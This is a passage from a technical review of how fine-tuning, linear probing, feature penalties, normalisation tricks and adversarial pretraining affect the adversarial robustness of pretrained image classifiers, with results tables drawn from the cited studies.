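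The score also no longer predicts robustness once training updates the feature extractor, because it describes the old g. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning changed the CIFAR-100 model's score from 0.98 to 8.93 and the ImageNet model's from 15.7 to 12.6. Both theorems still hold for the finished classifier, but only if the developer measures the score after training. Nern and colleagues found that the score before full fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterward. Full fine-tuning sometimes preserved more robustness than linear probing and sometimes less.

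### Why smaller head weights help

With linear probing only the head can change, and the limit in Theorem 1 shrinks in proportion to M(W). L2 regularisation, a common way to keep weights small, adds a penalty on their squared size to the training loss. For CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, regularisation cut the length of the longest row from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. For ImageNet features on CIFAR-10, it cut the length from 1.9 to 1.4 and the increase from 4.14 to 3.57.

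A smaller increase in loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer changed predictions. Halving all the weights in the worked example reduces the margin to 1.5 and the weight distance to 0.75. The classifier becomes less confident, but the tolerated shift is still 2, so its predictions are just as easy to change.

Regularisation can do more than this because it acts during training. The ordinary loss falls as margins widen, and the penalty rises as weights grow, so training tends towards a head that gets its margins from well-placed boundaries rather than large weights. If the margins shrink proportionally less than the weight distances, the tolerated shift grows. Nern and colleagues report the losses of their regularised heads but not the robust accuracies, so their test supports regularising the head, as Theorem 1 suggests, but does not show that fewer predictions changed.

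### Newer bounds

Later work has concentrated on finding a reliable upper limit on the feature shift, which the theorems leave open. One approach uses the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε, then s(x) ≤ Lε. In the worked example, L = 10 would make the prediction safe against any perturbation shorter than 2 / 10 = 0.2. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies the same argument to classifiers that compare an image's features with stored examples of each class, and trains the extractor to have a small L near the data.

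For an ordinary pretrained network, nobody knows a useful value of L. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper limit, but Brau and colleagues explain that it is usually far too high. For example, fifty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.2 give a product above 9,000, although a single perturbation is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum amount in every layer. Adversarial training makes a network more robust in practice but doesn't provide a proven limit. Brau and colleagues instead recommend networks whose layers have known constants by design, but this is little help to someone who has already chosen a pretrained model.

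In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) replace the linear head of a pretrained image encoder. They fit a Gaussian to each class's features, assign a new image to the class that fits best, and compute a safe radius from the margin and the encoder's Lipschitz constant near that image. On CIFAR-10 they report 90.14% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images both correctly classified and certified as stable, is 78.2% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0.

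These numbers are far above the 13.4% from Theorem 2, but the comparison is not fair. A perturbation that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also fine-tune the encoder, which was already adversarially trained, so their results don't show what a frozen encoder guarantees. Finally, their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant can be too low, which would make the certified radius too large.

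A stronger guarantee for frozen encoders comes from Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and average the resulting features. The average changes slowly as the image changes, even when the encoder itself does not, and this holds for any encoder whose features have length 1. The guarantee takes the form

cos( attacked features, clean features ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(R) − ε/σ ) − 1

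where the attacked features come from the smoothed encoder, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. R measures how well the encoder tolerates noise. To get it, take the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features, add 1 and divide by 2. If that average is 0.90, then R = 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 an attack of Euclidean length 0.25 cannot push the cosine below about 0.75. A cosine of 1 would mean that the features still point in the same direction.

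Xia and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about predictions much as Theorem 2 does, by calculating how far the features can rotate before the predicted class changes. They tested frozen encoders trained to match images with captions, using 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes. The best, SigLIP 2, had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and 64.0% at 1.0. CLIP, an older encoder, had 72.6% and 50.0%.

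The certificates depend heavily on two small networks that Xia and colleagues trained, one to remove noise from the image and one to adjust the features. Without them, CLIP's certified accuracy at 1.0 drops from 50.0% to 6.6%. Each certificate also requires 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Under actual attacks at the same limit, the CLIP classifier kept about 87% accuracy, well above the certified accuracy, but those attacks were designed to distort the features and not specifically to cause a wrong prediction.

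Other researchers have looked for a measure related to the sensitivity score that a developer can reduce during training. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) split the adversarial loss on a new task into the clean loss and a term that needs no labels. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result with a contrastive loss, which is low when an attacked image's features stay close to those of the original and far from those of other images. As in Theorem 1, the limit on the increase in loss is higher when the head responds more sharply to changes in the features. The contrastive loss is more practical than the sensitivity score because contrastive losses are already a standard way to train on unlabelled images.

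None of these bounds explains why adversarial pretraining should produce stable features for a task the model has never seen. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) offers an explanation for a simplified network. It assumes that every input mixes a few hidden features, in the same way for the old and new tasks. If adversarial pretraining leads each neuron to respond to only one hidden feature, the classifier stays robust even when its head is trained on clean data. Ordinary pretraining can minimize its loss with neurons that respond to many features at once, which makes the resulting classifier fragile.

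*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much data such a transfer needs. In its setting, developers adversarially train one feature extractor on several source tasks and then adversarially train a new linear head. The paper bounds the gap between the final adversarial loss and the best achievable loss. The part of the bound that comes from learning the extractor shrinks as the total data from all source tasks grows, so the new task's own examples are needed only to learn the much simpler head. This supports the hope that a well-resourced provider can supply robustness to users with little data.

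The proof assumes that the source tasks are diverse enough to cover the new task and that the images in all the tasks come from the same distribution. The second assumption does not hold for the move from ImageNet photographs to enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where Nern and colleagues saw the sensitivity score rise twelvefold.

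## What happens to robustness when the whole network is fine-tuned

Linear probing limits clean accuracy because the new head can only recombine features that the extractor already produces. Nern and colleagues adapted a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was 70.9% with only a new head trained, compared with 94.2% when they updated all the layers. Most developers would want to avoid losing those 23 percentage points.

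### Why training on clean images can erase robustness

Full fine-tuning on clean data looks for the weights that

minimise over W and g the average of L(W g(x), y)

This expression contains no attacked image x + δ, so it doesn't measure whether features are stable under perturbation. Two extractors that produce identical features for every training image have the same loss when given the same head, even if a small perturbation barely changes the features of one and completely changes those of the other. Training will therefore replace stable features whenever less stable ones lower the loss on clean images.

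Less stable features often lower robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts a simple model from earlier work to explain why. The label y is −1 or +1. One input feature follows the label closely, and many others follow it only weakly. Each of the weak features is random, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With η = 0.03, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But when a classifier averages 10,000 of them, the noise mostly cancels and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift would make little difference to the one strong feature. Adversarial training penalises the use of the weak features, but training on clean images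 rewards it.

Li and colleagues also argue from this model that updating more weights makes a network more vulnerable. The argument doesn't work, because their derivation treats the contributions of the old weights and of the update as independent, although both multiply the same features. In their version of full fine-tuning, the update doubles every weight, which leaves all predictions unchanged. The model explains why fragile features are attractive, but experiments are needed to determine how much damage a given fine-tuning method does.

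### Two robust models with opposite results

Nern and colleagues adapted their robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models to three tasks in three ways. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Source → target | ε | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
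| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 8/255 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 1/255 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

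Full fine-tuning removed more than nine tenths of the CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but more than doubled the ImageNet model's.

As before, rows with different values of ε are not comparable, so the fine-tuned ImageNet model was not necessarily the more robust of the two. But methods within the same row can be compared, and those comparisons do show the reversal.

The difference probably comes from how well the frozen features suited the new images. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain the same kind of small photograph, so the CIFAR-100 model's features were already stable on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning made them much less stable, raising the sensitivity score ninefold. The ImageNet model's features were unstable on enlarged CIFAR-10 images from the start, so they had little stability to lose. Fine-tuning let that network adjust to the blocky pictures, which lowered the score somewhat.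 Fashion-MNIST is the extreme case, where the score fell from 53.2 to 9.0 and robust accuracy rose from zero to 63.5%.

On Intel Image, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, fine-tuning the ImageNet model raised the sensitivity score from 2.7 to 3.8, and the attack then increased the loss by 0.32 instead of 0.14. Even so, the attack does not seem to have caused more wrong predictions than before. Perhaps the features became less stable, but an attack limited to 1/255 was too weak to cause more errors.

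A shorter training run does not explain the reversal. Both models had the same learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the ImageNet model went through about twice as many updates on CIFAR-10. The networks and their adversarial training also differed, and Nern and colleagues did not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the images.

They suggest that a high sensitivity score on the new images, though a bad sign for linear probing, may mean that full fine-tuning would preserve more robustness. This is plausible, but two source models and three tasks are not much evidence for a general rule.

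### Training the head first

A new head starts with random weights. Early in full fine-tuning, the gradients reach the extractor through this head, so they push the features in directions that have little to do with the new task. The features may change a great deal, for no benefit, before the head works well.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed first training only the head, with the extractor frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network starting from that head. The first stage takes little compute, so the two stages together take about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning.

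The aim was accuracy under distribution shift, where the test images differ from the training images, for example in style or place of origin. Average accuracy on these tests was 59.3% after full fine-tuning, 66.2% after linear probing, and 68.9% after linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. The combination also had the highest average accuracy, 85.7%, on test images similar to the training images.

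The method is less reliable against attacks. In the table above, it beat ordinary full fine-tuning on all three tasks with the ImageNet model, though by only 0.1 points on Intel Image. With the CIFAR-100 model, it was much better on Intel Image (27.1% compared with 7.5%) and slightly worse on the other two tasks, and it did not come near the robust accuracy of linear probing on any of the three. The second stage lasted half as many epochs as ordinary full fine-tuning, so some of the benefit may come simply from changing the extractor less.

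The failure on CIFAR-10 is surprising because training the head first left the features more stable (a score of 6.44 instead of 8.93). Theorem 1 may explain it. The theorem's limit on the increase in loss depends on the score multiplied by the length of the head's longest row. Linear probing produced a head with large weights, and full fine-tuning kept them, so that length was 4.42, compared with 1.31 in ordinary full fine-tuning. The products are about 28 and 12, and the attack raised the loss by 14.1 and 8.7 respectively. On Intel Image, however, the same calculation ranks the two methods in the wrong order, so head size can't fully explain the results. Regularising the head in the first stage might still help, but Nern and colleagues tried regularisation only with linear probing on its own.

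### Holding the new features near the old ones

If the loss does not reward stable features, a developer can add a term that does. Shafahi and colleagues took the idea from Learning without Forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. They wanted the network to keep its robustness while it learned to classify CIFAR-10. Their loss is

L(W g(x), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g\*(x)‖₂

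where g\* is the robust extractor as it was before fine-tuning, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training goes as follows.

1. Run every training image of the new task through the robust source model once, and store its features g\*(x).
2. Train only the head for the first 10,000 steps, with the extractor frozen.
3. For another 10,000 steps, update the extractor as well. The penalty now grows as the features of each image move away from the stored ones. The batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network, stay as they were.

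The method trains only on clean images, so it avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. Storing the features saves a second forward pass at every step, but it rules out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images. The stored features come from the original image, and Shafahi and colleagues found that they were too different from the features of an altered copy to be used for both.

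They transferred a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10 with several values of λ, and attacked the results with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 5% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 19% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 23% |
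| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 25% |
| Frozen extractor | 72.05% | 17.70% | 25% |

The first row is in effect ordinary full fine-tuning, and almost no robustness survived it. Most of the change happens between weights of 0.001 and 0.005, where clean accuracy falls by 7 points and robust accuracy rises by 13. At 0.005 the model is as robust as the one with the frozen extractor, and its clean accuracy is 7 points higher. Higher weights mostly lower clean accuracy. As Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge, the slight rise in robust accuracy at 0.1 may not be a gain in stability, since a model with higher clean accuracy than the frozen one has more correct predictions that can survive an attack.

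The penalty gives a better compromise than freezing, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The model's clean accuracy of 79.35% is still well below 89.07%, and only 22% of its correct predictions survive the attack.

The best weight also varies with the task. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred a model from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other, frozen features gave 58.48% clean accuracy and 15.86% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning with a λ of 0.005 left only 10.52% robust accuracy. Doubling λ to 0.01 raised it to 15.68%, with 63.32% clean accuracy. At a λ of 0.1, clean accuracy dropped to 55.14%, below that of the frozen extractor. A developer would therefore need to try several values and test each resulting model against attacks.

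When the task stayed the same, a far smaller weight was enough. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 model on clean CIFAR-100 images with λ = 0.00005. Clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%, and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.44%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, there was no gain in robustness, but no real loss either. This suggests clean images alone do not wipe out robustness. The damage seems to depend on how much the network has to change, and a new task requires more change.

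It is not obvious that the penalty should work at all, because it compares features only on clean images. The triangle inequality makes the gap visible:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g\*(x + δ)‖ + ‖g\*(x + δ) − g\*(x)‖ + ‖g\*(x) − g(x)‖

The left side is how far an attack moves the new features. On the right, the middle term is small if the source model is robust on these images, and the penalty reduces the last term. But nothing in the training controls the first term, which is the distance between the new and old features on the attacked image. So the method relies on the two extractors staying close near the training images as well as on them. The results suggest they do when λ is large enough, at least under a PGD attack.

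### Keeping the pretraining statistics

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried the same penalty in adversarial fine-tuning, where the developer also trains on attacked images of the new task. They started from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet and computed the penalty on the attacked images, which also holds down the first term of the inequality. The penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs in 257 classes, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Training on ImageNet images alongside those of the new task failed in the same way.

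They suggest that such penalties may be too strong and interfere with learning the new task. This isn't entirely convincing, because they tried several penalty weights and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. Another possible explanation is that adversarial fine-tuning already rewards features that are stable on the new task's images, so copying the old features adds little.

TWINS, short for Two-Wing Normalisation, preserves much less of the source model. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each of its inputs and divides by a standard deviation. During training it normally computes both from the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of them to use after training. Fine-tuning gradually overwrites the averages from pretraining. TWINS keeps those pretraining averages in a second copy of the network, which shares all the weights outside these layers with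 the first.

1. Attack the adaptive copy, which normalises with the current batch, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255.
2. Pass half of the attacked images through the adaptive copy and the other half through the frozen copy, which normalises with the means and standard deviations from ImageNet.
3. Add the two losses, with an adjustable weight on the frozen copy's, and update the shared weights.
4. After training, discard the frozen copy.

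Each image passes through only one copy, so the method takes hardly more computation than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks, using AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Target task | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, TWINS | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, TWINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 91.24% | 48.46% | 49.81% |
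| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 70.72% | 23.47% | 26.73% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% | 76.86% | 43.85% | 43.69% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 65.74% | 68.09% | 22.82% | 22.33% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09% | 64.98% | 12.30% | 14.37% |

Clean accuracy rose on every task, by 2.18 points on average. Robust accuracy rose on three tasks and fell slightly on two, for an average gain of 1.21 points. Both average gains are much smaller than the differences between tasks.

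Inherited robustness accounts for only some of the gains. When Liu and colleagues replaced the ImageNet statistics in the frozen copy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both clean and robust accuracy fell, so the pretraining statistics matter. But on some tasks this version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, even without any statistics from the source model.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from how normalisation affects gradients. If all the weights feeding into a batch normalisation layer grow tenfold, the layer divides out the factor, so its output stays the same and the gradient for those weights becomes ten times smaller. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can therefore enlarge the gradients by shrinking the weights, which also makes the updates noisier. The frozen copy divides by fixed numbers, so shrinking its weights does not have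 this effect. Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients with TWINS, generally without more relative noise. They also found that TWINS reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then declines. On CIFAR-100, the drop from the best to the final model shrank from 2.86 points to 0.52.

These larger gradients moved the weights away from their pretrained values faster than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did. A model can evidently stay robust even if its weights don't stay close to those values.

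Preserving the normalisation isn't enough without adversarial training either. Shafahi and colleagues also left their batch normalisation layers unchanged, and with a negligible feature penalty they got only 0.61% robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues' method also applies only to networks that store such averages. Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, and Liu and colleagues left extending the method to them for future work.

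Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, use several encoders instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust. They combine two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean images, and use the encoders' confidence to choose between them. The defence is for attackers who work from the public encoder alone, who are easier to defend against than attackers with full access to the finished model.

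### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

Almost all measurements so far have been made on finished models. Li and colleagues instead followed robustness through training, testing every 50 steps at first and less often later. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods on six datasets, using five of the datasets for attacks and one for distribution shift.

Their source model was a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images without adversarial training. The experiments therefore show how an ordinary model's vulnerability develops, not how a robust model loses its inherited robustness. The attack was PGD with 15 steps and ε = 1/255, the same small limit that Nern and colleagues used for their ImageNet model.

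On Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with all the fine-tuning methods, and robust accuracy always peaked in the first three epochs.

Some of the early rise is trivial, since a model with a random head makes almost no correct predictions for an attack to change. The later fall is more informative because it happened while clean accuracy was high. Li and colleagues interpret it much as the simple model would suggest, with fine-tuning first using the general features from pretraining and later picking up fragile details of the new dataset that add the last few points of accuracy.

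A standard model can have 10% to 25% robust accuracy at ε = 1/255, so the robust ImageNet model that Nern and colleagues tested, which scored 38.4% at that limit after full fine-tuning, may not have inherited all of its robustness. Their comparison did not include a standard ImageNet model, and the tasks and networks are too different to subtract one figure from the other.

Besides linear probing and full fine-tuning, Li and colleagues tested five parameter-efficient methods:

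- BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.
- Adapter inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones.
- Compacter does the same, but builds the inserted layers from fewer numbers.
- LoRA adds a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin ones, to the weight matrices in the attention layers, where a transformer relates different parts of the image to one another.
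- (IA)³ multiplies some of the network's internal values by learned factors.

For each method, the researchers took the snapshots from training and discarded any that another snapshot beat on both clean and robust accuracy. The remaining snapshots form the Pareto frontier, the method's best compromises between the two. The researchers then compared the methods by the area under this frontier, where a larger area means a better combination of clean and robust accuracy.

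| Target task | BitFit | Adapter | LoRA | Compacter | (IA)³ | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| CUB-200 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

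BitFit did best on the two simple tasks, with an area 81.5% above the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter did best on the three complex ones, by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (These percentages follow from the table. The paper's text attaches some of them to the wrong datasets.)

Li and colleagues conclude that simple tasks call for small changes at the edges of the network and complex tasks for changes in and around the attention layers. The table supports this only weakly. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on every complex task and far ahead of it on CIFAR-10, so it looks like the safer choice overall. LoRA and Adapter also work in or around the attention layers, and Adapter inserts its layers in the same places as Compacter, but both did worse than BitFit on all five tasks.

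Full fine-tuning was below average everywhere, which fits the other evidence. Linear probing was also below average everywhere, although it preserved the most robustness in the CIFAR-100 model of Nern and colleagues. These results are compatible because freezing the extractor preserves whatever stability its features have, and the features of a standard model have little.

The tasks also differ in how much robustness the model loses during the last gains in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy stayed fairly steady over the final 2 points of clean accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, but dropped sharply over the final 10 points on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the finer distinctions these tasks require, such as telling apart 200 species of bird that were mostly grouped together in the pretraining data. A developer who cares about robustness could stop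 fine-tuning before the drop and accept lower clean accuracy. Li and colleagues left adversarially trained models to later work, so whether robustness has a similar early peak when those models are fine-tuned is an open question.

### Other properties that fine-tuning can weaken

Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness to distribution shift, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the settings. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image models on one variant of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the others. A vision transformer first pretrained on two billion captioned web images lost 38.1 points of accuracy on average, and training the head first only reduced the loss to 37.1. A different optimiser with a much lower learning rate reduced it to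 4.8. Networks of the same design pretrained only on labelled ImageNet images did much better, ranging from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.3-point gain. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for their own ImageNet-pretrained model, whose accuracy under distribution shift levelled off during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can similarly weaken a language model's trained refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless.

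## Adversarial training during fine-tuning, and what pretraining adds to it

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to erode robustness, so a developer who needs a robust model can train for robustness again on the new task. This adversarial fine-tuning may produce a robust model even if it inherited no robustness from the starting model. To find out what the starting model contributed, researchers have to repeat the adversarial fine-tuning from a different starting point, such as random weights or a standard pretrained model.

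### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) showed that pretraining can give a network higher robust accuracy than long training from scratch. Other researchers had argued in 2018 that pretraining only saves time, because a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy. Hendrycks et al. adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR for five epochs (passes through the training data). For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architecture on CIFAR alone for 100 epochs. The attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

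| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

With pretraining, robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, and clean accuracy barely changed. Without it, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified all its attacked training images but fewer than half of the attacked test images, so it lacked data rather than capacity. ImageNet pretraining added more than a million images, which did not have to show the same objects as CIFAR-10. In a test with smaller networks, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only 1.04 points.

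Even when Hendrycks and colleagues froze the extractor and adversarially trained only a new head, they got 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than adversarial training from scratch.

Pretraining worked well only with untargeted attacks, which push the model towards any wrong answer. Pretraining with targeted attacks, which push it towards one particular wrong class, or with no attacks gave no substantial robustness. The short fine-tuning may partly explain this, since five epochs at a low learning rate leave a standard model little time to become robust.

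### Pretraining without labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, trained the standard model for longer. They pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on one of three puzzles, which need no labels because a computer can generate the answers. In Selfie, the network picks the patch that fits a gap in the image. In Rotation, it predicts how many quarter turns the image has been rotated, and in Jigsaw, it finds the right order for shuffled pieces. They then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs and attacked the resulting models with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy.

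| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all layers | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Standard | Adversarial, all layers | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all layers | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pretrained blocks frozen | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Clean, pretrained blocks frozen | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
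| Adversarial | Clean, all layers | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Pretraining helped by about three points, with little difference between standard and adversarial pretraining. Averaged over the three puzzles, standard pretraining gave 50.8% and adversarial pretraining 50.4%. Adversarial pretraining also saved little time beyond what standard pretraining saved. The best model came after 99 epochs without pretraining, 45 to 60 with standard pretraining, and 46 to 50 with adversarial pretraining. By these numbers, standard pretraining provides nearly all of both benefits, although Chen and colleagues attribute them to adversarial pretraining.

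This is consistent with the ImageNet result, because Chen and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 images for pretraining and fine-tuning, so pretraining added no new data. When they pretrained on 150,000 similar images instead of 30,000, robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning rose by about one point. The puzzles may also have been a weak form of pretraining. *Robust Pretraining by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* replaced them with a contrastive task and reported robust accuracy 2.99 points higher on CIFAR-10.

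### Whether standard pretraining makes models more fragile

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) argued in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that standard pretraining harms robustness, whereas the results discussed so far make it look harmless at worst. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on a downstream task with ones fine-tuned from a standard ImageNet model, using only clean images to train both. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.5, evidently on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and so an eighth of the usual ImageNet limit.

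| Target task | Clean, from scratch | Clean, fine-tuned | Robust, from scratch | Robust, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 60.62% | 89.78% | 40.23% | 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.29% | 91.98% | 55.96% | 27.86% |
| Food | 74.52% | 78.93% | 28.24% | 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 95.54% | 57.33% | 1.34% |
| Alphabet (images of letters) | 100.00% | 99.94% | 99.92% | 2.90% |

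CIFAR-10 and Alphabet are the worst cases, because fine-tuning gained almost nothing in clean accuracy there and lost nearly all the robust accuracy.

To check where the fragility came from, Zhang and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to most images. Patterns computed on the ImageNet model also fooled the models fine-tuned from it, but had little effect on models trained from scratch. This is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit some fragile features rather than learning all of them anew. Attacks also tended to reduce accuracy more when the downstream images differed more from ImageNet.

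The evidence that training from scratch gives a more robust model is weaker. Under AutoAttack at the same ε (0.5), the scratch-trained Pets model had only 5.61% robust accuracy, compared with 1.04% for the fine-tuned one. On Flowers the order reversed, with 3.48% from scratch and 11.35% after fine-tuning. The scratch-trained Flowers model had kept 39.31% under PGD even at ε = 2, so PGD was clearly missing many adversarial examples. Even PGD reduced both CIFAR-10 models to about 1% or less at ε = 2, so neither training from scratch nor fine-tuning gave practically useful robustness on that task.

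Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in both. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at their small ε was 66.10% with adversarial pretraining alone, 74.53% with adversarial fine-tuning alone and 86.93% with both. On Pets, adversarial pretraining followed by fine-tuning on clean images did best, at 75.44%, compared with 31.56% for adversarial fine-tuning alone and 64.49% for both. Adversarial fine-tuning of the standard model also reduced clean accuracy on Pets from 89.78% to 40.28%.

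The paper's own method starts from the robust model and penalizes how far an attack can move the features relative to the size of the perturbation, a measure much like the adversarial sensitivity score. Of the methods compared, it had the highest robust accuracy on five of seven tasks, including 77.73% on Pets and 88.63% on CIFAR-10.

### Parameter-efficient methods and robust heads

Full fine-tuning can replace fragile features, but parameter-efficient methods keep most of the pretrained weights, so they depend more on the starting model. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), Hua, Gu and colleagues tested how much more by adversarially fine-tuning two kinds of vision transformer with six methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing, Adapter, LoRA, updating only the bias terms, and visual prompt tuning, which inserts learned vectors at every layer. They trained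 with seven-step PGD and tested with ten-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

When fine-tuning started from a standard ImageNet model, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256. Linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech-256 and CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising because no head can stabilise features that an attacker can change almost freely. Full fine-tuning did best. Starting from CLIP was no better than starting from the standard ImageNet model, although CLIP had been trained on far more images. Adversarial fine-tuning can also serve a different purpose, which is to make CLIP's encoder itself robust.

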